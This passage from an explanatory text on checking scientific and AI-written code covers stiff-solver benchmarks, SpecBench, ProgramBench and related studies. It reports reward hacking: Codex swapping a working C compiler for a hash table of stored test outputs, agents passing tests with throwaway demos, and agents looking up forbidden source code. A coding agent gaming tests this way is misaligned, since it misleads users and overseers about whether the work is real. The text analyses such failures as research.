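Choosing a method is also a central problem in solving differential equations. Euler's method gave wildly growing values for dy/dt = −y when the step size was 2.5, although the true solution shrinks to zero. In general, for dy/dt = −λy, each step of size h multiplies y by 1 − hλ, so the values stay bounded only if h is no larger than 2/λ. When λ is 50,000, the solution is practically zero after a thousandth of a second, but the method still has to take at least 25,000 steps for every second it simulates.

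An equation is *stiff* when the steps have to be this small to keep the calculation stable, rather than to follow the shape of the solution. Euler's method is *explicit*, meaning it calculates the next value directly from the current one. An *implicit* method puts the unknown next value on both sides of the equation. In the same example, this gives next = y − hλ × next, which rearranges to next = y/(1 + hλ). The value shrinks towards zero for any step size. For more complicated equations, the computer has to solve for the next value at every step, so each step takes longer.

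On stiff problems, an implicit solver can need far fewer steps than an explicit one. *Right shape, wrong time* (2026) compares two solvers from MATLAB, a commercial package for numerical work, on a simple model of a flame. As the problem became stiffer, the number of steps the explicit solver needed in the stiff part grew from 9 to 301,416, while the implicit solver needed between 5 and 11 throughout.

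Large numbers in an equation are often a sign of stiffness. *Accelerating massive ensembles of ordinary differential equations* (2026) uses a standard stiff test, the Robertson system, in which three chemicals react at rates set by constants as different as 0.04 and 30 million. "Large numbers mean a stiff equation" is therefore a useful heuristic, and Gaonkar, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SciML Agents*, wrote equations on which it fails. One of them is

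dy/dt = (20,000 (sin²t + cos²t) − 20,000) y + cos t.

Because sin²t + cos²t is always 1, the large numbers cancel and leave dy/dt = cos t, which any explicit method can solve easily. Other equations hid the cancellation in inverse functions, such as the sine of an arcsine, or in expanded powers such as (t − 5)⁴. A model had to choose between an explicit and an implicit solver, and the explicit solver was always correct.

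One model simplified the equation above correctly. But when the coefficient of y was 50,000 (cos 2t − 2cos²t + 1), which is also always zero, GPT-4.1 cited the large number as its reason for choosing an implicit solver. For one of the expanded powers, it calculated the coefficient at t = 0 as 625 instead of 0.

Gaonkar and colleagues presented each equation with both a basic prompt and a guided one. The guided prompt included typical values for stiff and non-stiff problems and an instruction to simplify the equation first. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

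| Model | Trigonometry, basic | Trigonometry, guided | Expanded powers, basic | Expanded powers, guided | Inverse functions, basic | Inverse functions, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 17.4 | 56.5 | 50.0 | 83.3 | 10.9 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.7 | 100 | 92.6 | 100 | 76.4 | 100 |
| Qwen3 235B | 89.1 | 97.8 | 100 | 100 | 96.4 | 100 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | 54.4 | 89.1 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 89.1 | 98.2 |
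| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-4.1 got every equation right when told to simplify, so it could evidently do the trigonometry, but without that instruction it usually didn't attempt it. Qwen3 8B, a far smaller model than Llama 3.1 405B, didn't need the instruction once it could reason before answering.

A model that answered "explicit" to everything would also get a perfect score, because explicit was always correct. The test contained no similar-looking equations that were stiff, so the scores can't distinguish careful simplification from a preference for explicit solvers. In a few cases, the printed reasoning supports careful simplification. A better test would pair each equation with a copy in which one number has changed and the terms no longer cancel. For example, replacing the second 20,000 with 70,000 leaves dy/dt = −50,000y + cos t, which is stiff.

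Choosing the wrong solver also does less harm than using the wrong formula for the two balls. An implicit solver usually gets the right answer to an easy equation but takes longer. An explicit solver that adjusts its step size can often solve a stiff equation too, but needs a great many steps. A tester who compares only the final numbers could therefore miss a bad choice of solver, and would have to measure running time as well.

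In a second test, Gaonkar and colleagues had models write complete programs to solve differential equation problems described in words, such as how a capacitor loses its charge. GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 of these problems with solutions. The researchers trained several small models on 900 of them and kept 100 for testing. Qwen3 0.6B solved 17 of the 100 to within 1% before training and 85 afterwards. Most of the gain came from an increase in the number of programs that ran at all, from 27 to 97.

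The same model wrote the training problems and the held-out test problems from the same instructions, so the two sets were similar. Each problem also needed an exact solution in the form of a formula, which most equations in research lack. *Training Numerical Intelligence via Auto-Diagnosis and Skill Discovery* (2026) set a harder test with published models of biological systems, many of them stiff. It used 39 families of models to develop its method and a different 72 to test it, and measured both error and running time. On the unseen families, the solvers that a language model wrote with the method were faster and more accurate than those it wrote without it.

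### Which kind of change was harder

New conditions were harder than new numbers for most models. The table compares the two for the nine configurations that attempted the traps. Each figure is the percentage-point drop in score from the original problems to the changed ones, so a negative figure means the model did better after the change.

| Configuration | Drop on new numbers | Drop on new conditions |
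|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning | −0.6 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, reasoning | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, no reasoning | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, no reasoning | −0.6 | 10.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, reasoning | 2.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, no reasoning | 1.7 | 9.5 |

The columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the first covers 346 problems and the second only 67, and the scoring differs slightly. But the scoring difference is unlikely to explain why some drops are 9 or 20 points while others are less than 3.

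Ran and colleagues prefer a different measure: how often a model fails a trap when it solved the original problem in the same run. This rate ranges from 3% for the strongest configurations to 36% for Qwen 3.5 9B without reasoning. The measure overstates the effect of the traps on unreliable models, which would sometimes fail even if nothing had changed. Qwen 3.5 9B without reasoning solved more than a third of the unchanged problems in some runs but not in others.

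For GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two drops are about the same size. Ran and colleagues describe even the best models as weak when conditions rule out a familiar method, but GPT-5.5 with reasoning failed only about 8 of its 201 attempts at traps. The selection of traps may have inflated its score, because GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of the 67 and the set excluded any trap that no leading model could solve.

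## The compiler that stored the expected answers

The models that solved the atmospheric-science problems never saw the expected answers and could try again only if their code failed to run. *Coding agents*, which are language models that can edit files, run programs and read the results, often have a set of tests and can keep revising a program until it passes them. Because the agent has revised the program to pass those tests, passing them is weaker evidence that the program works on other inputs.

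*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compares how coding agents perform on visible and hidden tests across 30 programming tasks. The smallest task is a reader for JSON, a common data format, with a reference implementation of about 1,500 lines of code. The largest is the core of an operating system, with about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent receives a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, each of which checks a single feature. The hidden tests, 93 on average, combine the same features in the way a user would. The specification requires these combinations, and the reference implementation passes both sets of tests.

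The *held-out gap* compares the two results:

held-out gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests.

A program that passes 90% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 30 percentage points. A program that doesn't run fails every test and has a gap of zero, so the gap means little without the hidden score.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, define an "evaluation gap" as the probability that a program passes every visible test minus the probability that it passes every hidden test. A program that passes 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones adds nothing to this gap, because it doesn't pass every test in either set.

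### A table in place of a compiler

One SpecBench task is to write a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can carry out. It normally splits the text into words and symbols, works out how they fit together, and generates instructions for each part. OpenAI's agent Codex produced a program that did none of this:

1. While developing it, the agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, an established C compiler that was already on the machine, and collected their outputs.
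2. It calculated a *hash* of each test program, which is a short code that serves as a fingerprint of the text.
3. It stored the hashes and the outputs in a table that took up 2,900 lines.
4. When the finished "compiler" receives a C program, it calculates the hash, finds the matching output in the table, and generates instructions that print it.

This program passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the hidden ones. It is a lookup table, like the variance program that stored three lists. Changing one character of a text almost always changes its hash, so a tester could probably have exposed the table by changing one number in a visible test.

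The same run had already produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. But the agent was working inside AIDE, a search procedure that keeps many versions of a program and selects the one with the highest visible score. The table therefore replaced the compiler, which raised the visible score by 44 points and lowered the hidden score by 43.

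Choosing by the hidden score would have kept the real compiler, but the hidden tests would then have influenced the choice of program and would no longer have been held out. A developer who selects versions this way needs a third set of tests for the final check. Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably fix the problem either. The gap persisted in all three search procedures that Zhao and colleagues tried, and the largest gaps often grew as the search went on.

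### A database whose features worked only separately

Another task is to build a database that answers queries in the language SQL. A query that combines several features might look like this:

```
SELECT departments.city, COUNT(*)
FROM employees
JOIN departments ON employees.dept = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.city
HAVING COUNT(*) > 10
```

`JOIN` matches each employee with a department, `GROUP BY` groups the employees by city, and `HAVING` keeps only the cities with more than ten. `SELECT` then returns each city and its number of employees.

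Agents often wrote a separate piece of code for each feature. One such program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points. Its `GROUP BY` code could not find columns that came from a `JOIN`, because the pieces had no shared record of which columns existed. In the query above, it would fail to find the city.

Nothing in this program was a stored answer. In the terms of the temperature example, the hidden queries were a shift in combination, like asking for Rankine to kelvin after seeing only Celsius to Fahrenheit. (The percentage is also coarse. This task has 11 hidden tests, so each one is worth about nine points.)

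A hidden SpecBench test differs from the visible ones in two ways, since it is new and it usually combines features. A third set, with new tests of single features, would separate the two effects:

gap = (visible − new single-feature) + (new single-feature − combined).

All of the stored-answer compiler's 97 points would fall in the first bracket, because it stores no answer for any new program. Most of the database's 65 points would probably fall in the second. SpecBench has no such third set, so its gap combines the two.

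*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, gives an idea of how large the first part can be. When the task was to improve an existing agent, the chosen version gained 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on held-out cases from the same pool. More than four-fifths of the gain did not carry over to the held-out cases, even without any deliberate shift in the inputs.

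### Larger programs and weaker models

The gap tended to be wider on larger tasks. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines in the reference implementation, and 100 points among those with more than 25,000. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile, the gap that only a tenth of runs exceed. The line rises by 27 or 28 points (the paper gives both figures) for every tenfold increase in size, or about 8 points for each doubling.

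That slope describes the bad runs rather than the typical one, and program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Larger tasks also differ from smaller ones in other ways. Seven of the nine smallest tasks are in Python, whereas all the largest are in C or Go, which leave more of the detailed work to the programmer. The study's roughly 2,000 runs cover only 30 tasks, so repeated runs add little information about the effect of size.

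Zhao and colleagues suggest that large programs have more features that must work together. Ten features need only ten tests if each test covers one, but they form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. As features are added, single-feature tests therefore cover a smaller share of what users might do.

Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores. Their visible scores were nearly the same as those of weaker models, so almost all the difference was in the hidden scores. A developer comparing models on the visible tests would have had little reason to prefer one to another. Even the strongest models had some gap. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under the three search procedures.

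### Adding combined features to the visible tests

To test whether agents neglect combinations because no visible test requires them, Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that do and kept the hidden tests the same. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks.

They conclude that richer tests help when an agent could already write the code but had nothing prompting it to. When the combinations are hard to program, more tests can add conflicting demands without making the problem easier. This is plausible, but a change in the gap between the visible and hidden scores can't confirm it by itself. Harder visible tests can narrow the gap by lowering the visible score, even if the program is no better. To confirm it, the hidden score would also have to rise.

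Adding more visible tests helped with the database, but it would not help with the table of stored answers, because the agent could store the answers to the new tests too.

### A compiler built against other tests

For comparison, Zhao and colleagues ran the compiler tests on Claude's C Compiler, which was not developed against SpecBench. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it using the GCC torture suite, a collection of more than 900 C programs for testing compilers. The table compares its results with those of the programs described above.

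| Program | Visible tests passed (%) | Hidden tests passed (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-answer compiler | 97 | 0 | 97 |
| Earlier compiler from the same run | 53 | 43 | 10 |
| SQL database | 100 | 35 | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8 | 83.3 | 14.5 |

Claude's C Compiler has a larger gap than the discarded compiler but passes almost twice as many hidden tests. Its gap is much smaller than the median of 55 points for agents that attempted this task with AIDE, but the comparison is uneven because those runs typically took two to four hours. Carlini, who ran the project at Anthropic, reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that Claude's C Compiler took two weeks and cost nearly $20,000.

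Most of the hidden tests that Claude's C Compiler failed were invalid programs that it wrongly accepted. The hidden set contains 238 valid C programs and 61 invalid ones, which a compiler should reject. Some of the invalid programs declare the same variable twice or pass three numbers to a function that takes two. Claude's C Compiler failed 50 tests. Zhao and colleagues report that it passed over 97% of the valid programs that combine features. If it did as well on all the valid programs, at least 43 of the 50 failures were invalid programs that it accepted. The torture suite had never exposed this fault because it checks only that valid programs give the right output.

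The size of the gap depends heavily on the mix of hidden tests. Of the 299 hidden tests, 150 came from the torture suite itself, so they were not held out for this compiler. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed 99 of the other 149, or 66%, and the gap is about 31 points instead of 14.5. But if the invalid programs are excluded, there is almost no gap.

Zhao and colleagues describe the compiler as the product of "continuous human supervision" and take the result as evidence that reward hacking also occurs when people guide the work. The compiler is weak evidence for this, because Carlini's first-hand account contradicts their description. He designed the tests and the working environment, but 16 agents wrote the code "without active human intervention". He also reports that the compiler passes 99% of the torture suite, while Zhao and colleagues say it passes the full suite. The two accounts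 also give different lengths for the compiler, 100,000 and 186,000 lines, perhaps because the agents kept changing it after Carlini wrote.

Random tests also found faults in how the compiler handled valid programs. Regehr (2026), whose research group develops tools that generate random C programs, cites an early trial in which the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one tool, Csmith, and 5 of 101 from another, YARPGen. One fault involved unsigned integers, which C treats as never negative. The expression `-8u` should wrap around to 4,294,967,288 in 32 bits, but the compiler could treat it as −8.

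Regehr had Codex repair the faults as he found them. After 11 repairs, he found no more faults using about 200,000 new programs from each tool. By the 3/N rule, the failure rate is below 0.0015%, with 95% confidence, for the kinds of programs each tool generates. This bound doesn't apply to other C programs, and Regehr expects that some of them would expose more faults.

Eleven repairs were enough, which is evidence that the compiler was not "irrevocably specialized" to its original tests, although Regehr points out that it could easily have been. Repairing the stored-answer compiler in the same way would require writing a compiler.

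### When a gap is reward hacking

Zhao and colleagues call the measure a "reward hacking gap" and treat any positive value as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests. They also describe reward hacking as improving a stand-in for the real goal while making the real result worse. Replacing the 7,900-line compiler with the table fits that description, because it raised the visible score from 53% to 97% and lowered the hidden score from 43% to 0%.

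A positive gap alone doesn't establish this. If an early version of the database passed 40% of the visible tests and 30% of the hidden ones, and a later version passed 100% and 35%, the gap would widen from 10 points to 65 even though the program had improved on both. An earlier version of the study, which dealt mainly with making programs run faster, used a measure closer to the description, counting a case as reward hacking only when the visible result improved and the hidden one did not.

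The argument for the broader use is that the hidden tests add no new requirements, so an agent that properly implemented the specification would pass both sets. That is true, but an agent can also fail the hidden tests after trying to implement the specification properly. Several of the study's findings support this explanation. Zhao and colleagues write that the SQL failure was not deliberate and that deliberate exploits were rare among the programs they classified. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if many failures came from limited ability. Claude's C Compiler can't have gamed SpecBench's visible tests, because its developers didn't use them.

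Sion and April describe two more ways tests can mislead, even when the agent isn't gaming them. The agent may misread the specification and write a program and tests that share the mistake. It may also read the specification correctly but test only the cases it thought of.

The broad label is practical because nobody has to judge what an agent was trying to do. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes agents that passed the tests with a throwaway demonstration while the library they had been asked for was unused or missing. A user would have been no better off if this had been an honest mistake. But the label covers failures that need different repairs. Stored answers have to be thrown out, while a database with working parts needs a shared record of its columns.

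In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three coding agents difficult competition problems, along with test files that the agents could read and edit. They ran hidden tests on the resulting programs and also had people read them. On the 145 problems with sound tests, the percentages they report work out to nine programs that passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Four were legitimate attempts, three used heuristics, and two were reward hacks. Each legitimate attempt failed only one hidden test, because it was too slow or missed an unusual case.

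Nine programs are too few to give a reliable proportion, and short competition problems differ from compilers and databases. Hidden tests also missed some of what the readers found. Three programs by Claude Code, then running Claude Sonnet 4, passed every visible and hidden test but relied on heuristics that did not solve the problem in general.

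## Rebuilding a program from its behaviour alone

The agent that stored a compiler's expected answers could do so only because it had the test programs. ProgramBench, a benchmark released in May 2026, hides every test and gives the agent a working copy of the program instead. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) took 200 published programs and removed the source code, the text that programmers write. They kept the documentation and the executable, a file that a computer can run but a person can't easily read. The agent has to write a new program that behaves the same way.

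The agent may run the original program any number of times, on any input. In the temperature example, it could call SciPy's function with any temperature but could not read its code. The agent can use any programming language, because the tests check only what a program prints, which files it creates or changes, and whether it reports success. John Yang told Snorkel AI that an earlier benchmark specified the language and the functions, which settled much of the design before the model started.

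Several restrictions stop the agent from getting the source code. It has no internet access, it can run the executable but not read the file, and the testers delete any copy of the original from its submission. In trials with internet access, the instructions prohibited looking up the code, but a panel of nine language-model judges still flagged 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs for cheating and about 20% of the runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, mostly for finding the source code.

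### One query to PROJ

Most of the 200 programs are everyday tools for searching text, managing files or developing software, but a few do scientific work. Yang and colleagues grouped the programs by difficulty. The last column shows the average percentage of tests that Claude Opus 4.7 passed across the program's whole difficulty group, not its result on that program alone.

| Program | What it does | Difficulty score | Group average (%) |
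|---|---|---|---|
| seqtk | Processes files of genetic sequences | 1.5 (easy) | 73.8 |
| bedtools2 | Compares regions of a genome | 3.0 (medium) | 52.1 |
| samtools | Handles DNA sequencing data | 3.1 (medium) | 52.1 |
| PROJ | Converts map coordinates | 4.4 (hard) | 25.0 |
| GDAL | Converts geographic data between formats | 5.4 (hard) | 25.0 |
| GROMACS | Simulates molecules | 5.6 (hard) | 25.0 |

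The difficulty score depends only on the length of the code and the number of libraries it uses, not on the mathematics, so a tool for displaying text files in colour has the same score as GROMACS.

PROJ shows what an agent can learn from a query. The following command converts a position to coordinates on a flat map:

```
echo 10 50 | proj +proj=merc +ellps=WGS84
```

The input is a longitude of 10° east and a latitude of 50° north. The options select the Mercator projection, familiar from wall maps, and WGS84, the slightly flattened model of the Earth that GPS uses. The output is 1113194.91 and 6413524.59, the distances in metres east and north of the map's origin.

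An agent might try the textbook formula for a perfectly round Earth. With R for the radius at the equator (6,378,137 metres), λ for the longitude in radians and φ for the latitude, it is

x = Rλ and y = R ln tan(45° + φ/2).

This gives exactly the right x, but y comes out as 6,446,275.84, which is almost 33 km too far north. Because the Earth is flattened, the program must subtract R × e × artanh(e sin φ) from y, where e is about 0.0818 and measures the flattening. At 50° north this is 32,751.25 metres, which accounts for the whole difference.

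On the equator, sin φ is zero and the correction disappears. An agent could query a thousand longitudes there and get the correct answer from the wrong formula every time, but a single query at 50° north would expose the mistake.

Other rules are easier to miss. PROJ normally treats a longitude of 190° east as 170° west, so x is about −18.9 million metres. A program that just applied the formula would return about 21.2 million. No query between −180° and 180° would reveal this wrapping, although the documentation describes an option, `+over`, that turns it off. The agent also has to find out how many decimal places to print and what happens at the pole, where the formula for y goes to infinity.

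### How an agent wrote the hidden tests

Nobody could write tests by hand for 200 programs of this size, so Yang and colleagues gave most of the work to an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5. Unlike the agents it would be testing, this one could read the source code. The procedure was as follows:

1. The agent studied the code, the documentation and any existing tests, and ran the program on varied inputs.
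2. It turned the observed behaviour into tests. One test for the database DuckDB loads a table in which Alice has the value 100 and Bob has 200, then asks for everyone above 150. The output must include Bob and not Alice.
3. It measured which lines of the source code ran during the tests, and wrote more tests to reach the remaining lines.
4. An automatic check flagged weak tests, such as those that required only that the program finish without an error, and the agent revised them.
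5. The researchers discarded any test that the original program did not pass every time, and any test that a dummy program could pass.

This produced 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. About a fifth came from the projects' own test collections. The check for weak tests cut the share that a dummy program could pass from 18.5% to 3.7%, and the four comparison models scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the stricter tests.

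*Line coverage* is the percentage of a program's lines that run during at least one test. In a sample of 100 programs, the generated tests covered 79.7% of the lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the developers' tests. Many of the developers' tests check small parts of the code separately. In the twelve projects that had their own tests of the whole program, the generated tests covered slightly less than the developers' tests, 62.2% compared with 66.1%.

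About a fifth of the average program never ran during testing, and a replacement could leave out whatever those lines do without lowering its score. The untested share was much larger for some programs. The tests ran 46.7% of the lines in FFmpeg, which converts audio and video, and 13% of those in Doxygen, which produces documentation. They ran roughly 20 to 40% of the lines in PROJ.

Tests with high coverage can also miss faults. Testing the `one_pass` variance program on one short list of small numbers runs every line, giving 100% coverage, but doesn't reveal the catastrophic cancellation. ProgramBench measures coverage on the original program, but the replacement has different code and may have faults in branches that the original lacks.

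The tests are a particularly poor measure of numerical accuracy. Yang and colleagues identified five programs, including PROJ, GDAL and GROMACS, whose output could depend on how a program rounds its intermediate results. They inspected the tests for these programs and found none that required matching the digits affected by rounding. Most tests checked options, file formats and text. This does not penalise a replacement that rounds differently but correctly, but even a perfect score on GROMACS would be weak evidence that the replacement simulates molecules accurately.

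### From no solved programs to 37

In the first results, none of the nine models passed every test for any of the 200 tasks. Yang and colleagues therefore also counted the tasks on which a model passed at least 95% of the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with six tasks (3%). Half of all runs passed less than about a third of their tests.

This raised the question of whether the tasks were possible at all, since the agent that wrote the tests had seen the source code and could target rare behaviour. Yang and colleagues replied that an agent can discover anything the tests check by running the original program, and their review found no test that used an undocumented option. This shows only that an agent could discover each behaviour if it tried the right input, not that it could find them all within six hours.

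Lieret (2026) announced on 12 May that GPT-5.5 had solved the first task at two reasoning settings, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other. The benchmark's leaderboard of 11 May (ProgramBench, 2026) lists GPT-5.5 at its highest setting with that one full solution (0.5%) and with 13.5% on the 95% measure.

Newer models do far better. The company Vals AI tests them on the same 200 tasks, with the same agent software and time limit, and publishes the results in *ProgramBench* (2026). The table shows the five models with the highest average pass rates on 12 October 2026.

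| Model | Average share of tests passed (%) | Tasks with at least 95% passed | Tasks fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.0 | 130 (65%) | 37 (18.5%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.4 | 100 (50%) | 11 (5.5%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85.3 | 92 (46%) | 6 (3%) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.7 | 82 (41%) | 5 (2.5%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 82.7 | 107 (53.5%) | 14 (7%) |

The 37 full solutions show that those tasks can be solved, but not whether the rest can. The models' ranking also depends on whether they are compared by average or by number of full solutions. Claude Fable 5.1 has the lowest average of the five but the second-highest number of full solutions. GPT-6 Astra comes within two points of Claude Opus 5.5's average but has less than a third as many full solutions.

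*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench for Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1. Fallback means that a less capable model answers in Fable 5's place, so its published scores may partly reflect another model's work.

### What 95% of the tests leaves open

Claude Opus 5.5 passed at least 95% of the tests on 130 programs, but failed at least one test on 93 of them. Passing 95% of the tests does not mean that a program works 95% of the time, because the tests are not a random sample of what users do. The agent that wrote them was trying to reach as many lines of code as possible.

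Suppose a replacement for a coordinate converter is run on 770 tests, the median number. It can fail 38 of them and still pass 95%. If those 38 were the only tests that converted coordinates, and the others checked options, help pages and error messages, a program that got every coordinate wrong would still pass 95%. The 38 failures might instead all concern an option that nobody uses.

If a fraction w of users' inputs falls into some category and the program handles a fraction p of them correctly, that category contributes w × p to the program's success rate in use. The test score uses the category's share of the tests instead of w. When the two shares differ, the test score can differ greatly from the success rate in use, and ProgramBench has no data on how people use the programs.

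Test failures also come in groups. One missing feature can cause a hundred tests to fail, while a subtle error in the central calculation might cause only one failure. Yang and colleagues warn that the percentage of tests passed doesn't reliably match the percentage of working functions, and recommend using the pass rate only to compare models.

Counting full solutions avoids this problem with percentages, but the count still depends on the choice of tests. The 3/N rule gives no bound here, because the tests aren't random draws from real use. A replacement for PROJ could pass every test and still mishandle a longitude of 190°, if no test used a longitude beyond 180°.

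### Whether models remember the source code

All 200 programs are public, so their source code may be in the models' training data. An agent that recognised PROJ could write down what it remembered and barely query the program. The near-zero initial scores show that models couldn't reproduce whole programs from memory, because an exact copy would pass every test. Press (2026), another of the benchmark's developers, argues that these scores show models don't memorise the answers, but a model could remember many parts of a program, such as the formula for the flattened Earth, and still fail at least one of several hundred tests.

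Yang and colleagues tested for recall by requiring each agent to use a different programming language from the original. A model that relied on memorised source code should then score lower. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, the other Claude and Gemini models scored about the same, and all three GPT models improved by 4.2%.

The test is only a partial check, mainly because a model that remembers a program in C can translate it into Python. The Mercator formula, for example, is the same in both. The requirement to use a different language from the original also changed nothing for many runs, since half of all runs had already done so without it. GPT-5.4 wrote 79% of its programs in Python, and none of the originals is mainly in Python, so at least 79% of its runs already met the requirement.

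The Claude Opus models usually chose Rust or Go, the languages of many of the originals, and the requirement often pushed them towards Python. Even without recall, their results may have dropped because they write better command-line tools in Rust and Go. Recall can't explain the gains of the GPT models, and Yang and colleagues suggest that models may be poor judges of which language suits them.

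The finished programs offer some evidence against word-for-word copying. Replacements that passed at least 75% of the tests had medians of 1,173 lines and 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files for the originals. But a shortened version of a remembered program would show the same pattern.

A stronger test would alter the original program's behaviour, as La Malfa and colleagues did with familiar algorithms. For example, testers could build a version of PROJ that leaves a longitude of 190° unchanged. An agent that relied on memory would probably still bring the longitude back into range, while one that relied on queries could discover the change.

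### Choosing what to ask

The agent's queries give it only a finite set of inputs and outputs, so different programs can still fit all of them. But the agent can choose each query after seeing the last answer, and a good choice can rule out far more of these programs than a random one.

Suppose a program accepts whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 and behaves differently above some limit that the documentation doesn't mention. An agent can try the number in the middle, see which half contains the limit, and repeat. Each query halves the range, and 2²⁰ is more than a million, so 20 queries are enough to find the exact limit. If the agent tried 20 random numbers instead, the closest ones below and above the limit would typically be almost 100,000 apart. The agent can choose queries this efficiently only if it already suspects that there is a single limit.

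The PROJ example has the same structure. The agent has two candidate formulas and can tell them apart only with queries for which they give different outputs, so more queries on the equator, where they agree, don't help.

Results from the first nine models fit this argument. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475 steps per task and Claude Opus 4.7 only 93, yet Opus 4.7 passed slightly more tests (51.2% against 48.5%). GPT-5.4 averaged 16 steps and passed about as many tests as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which averaged 94. Across all runs, the correlation between the number of steps and the share of tests passed was 0.27, so steps account for about 7% of the variation.

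This is indirect evidence, because the steps include writing and running code. For the four models that Yang and colleagues examined closely, queries to the original program made up between 23% and 34% of the actions. The number of steps was also not randomly assigned, and an agent may take more steps because a task is going badly. The October results also suggest that effort matters for passing the last few tests. Claude Opus 5.5 took an average of 2 hours and 24 minutes per task, and GPT-6 Astra took 27 minutes. Their average pass rates were close, but Opus 5.5 fully solved more than three times as many tasks.

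### Writing down the behaviour before coding

An agent can also obtain useful information and then fail to use it. *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example involving gomplate, a ProgramBench program that fills in text templates using a large collection of built-in functions. GPT-5.5 obtained the complete list of function groups on its fourth turn. It never mentioned six of the groups again in the remaining 25 turns and left them out of its finished program, which alone caused 126 tests to fail.

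A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, made a different mistake on the same task. It correctly read that the function `Seq`, which produces a sequence of numbers, takes whole numbers for the start, end and step. About 50 turns later, it wrote a version that accepted values of any type. It reworked that part five times over the next 140 turns without checking the documentation, and repeated the mistake each time. The final version failed 25 of the 43 tests that involved `Seq`.

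SpecFirst divides the work between two agents. The first queries the original program and writes a description of its behaviour, but writes no code. The description has six headings: overview, options, input, output format, error patterns and edge cases. The second agent then writes the new program and can consult the description, the documentation and the original.

Chen and colleagues identify four kinds of query that go beyond the documentation. Applied to PROJ, they might look like this:

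- *Limits of the accepted range*: a latitude of exactly 90°, or an empty line.
- *Errors*: a word in place of a number, or a projection that doesn't exist.
- *Combinations of options*: `+over` together with a map centred on a different longitude.
- *Nearly identical inputs*: 10 and 10.0, to see whether the output changes.

The evaluation used all 200 tasks and four models, including GPT-5.5 and the small Qwen model. SpecFirst raised the share of tests passed by 6.9% to 21.3%, depending on the model, compared with a single agent that queries the original program while coding. Its queries also covered 9.4% to 18.5% more of the program's behaviour. Its coding agent started writing earlier and produced longer, more complete programs.

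The gain could have come from better queries, from having the answers in a file so that the agent can't forget them, or from both. In GPT-5.5's attempt at gomplate, the file alone might have been enough, since the agent already had the list it needed. Some of the improvement may also reflect extra work, because the method allows the querying agent up to 1,000 turns and six hours of its own. One way to separate these effects would be to save the answers to a single agent's usual queries in a file and give that file to a new coding agent. Any improvement would then come from the file and not from better queries.

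A person can also read the description to see what the agent believed about the program before it wrote any code. If the section on edge cases for PROJ covered the poles but not longitudes beyond 180°, a reviewer who knew about maps could notice the omission and run the missing query. Without such a reviewer, the description contains only the behaviour the agent thought to look for.

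## Rewriting scientific software and comparing it with the original

The agents in ProgramBench could run the original program but never saw its source code. Scientists rewriting software from their own field usually have the code, a published description of the method and plenty of real data, so they can check a new version more thoroughly. The result still depends on which inputs and outputs they compare.

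### Chemistry problems in 2023

Early tests of scientific code used short problems instead of existing software. White, Hocky and colleagues (2023) wrote 84 problems in chemistry and related subjects for *Assessment of chemistry knowledge in large language models that generate code*. Each problem gave a model an unfinished Python function to complete, with a comment describing what it should do. For most problems, an automatic test ran the function and compared its result with the expected one. The best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, passed 75%.

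Automatic tests couldn't check answers to about two dozen of the problems, such as drawing a complicated plot. Nine of the researchers marked a slightly older model's answers to these problems and rated 57% as correct. The model was code-davinci-002.

One of these answers shows why people had to read the code. The function had to generate positions for a particle on a spring, each as often as the particle would visit it. At temperature T and stiffness k, the positions should have a variance of T/k. The model's program was correct except for one line, which picked every new position from between −1 and 1. With T = 1 and k = 100, the variance should be 0.01, so nearly all the true positions lie well inside that range, and the program would pass a test that used only stiff springs. Lowering k to 1 should raise the variance to 1, but the program gives about 0.29 because its positions can never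 leave the range.

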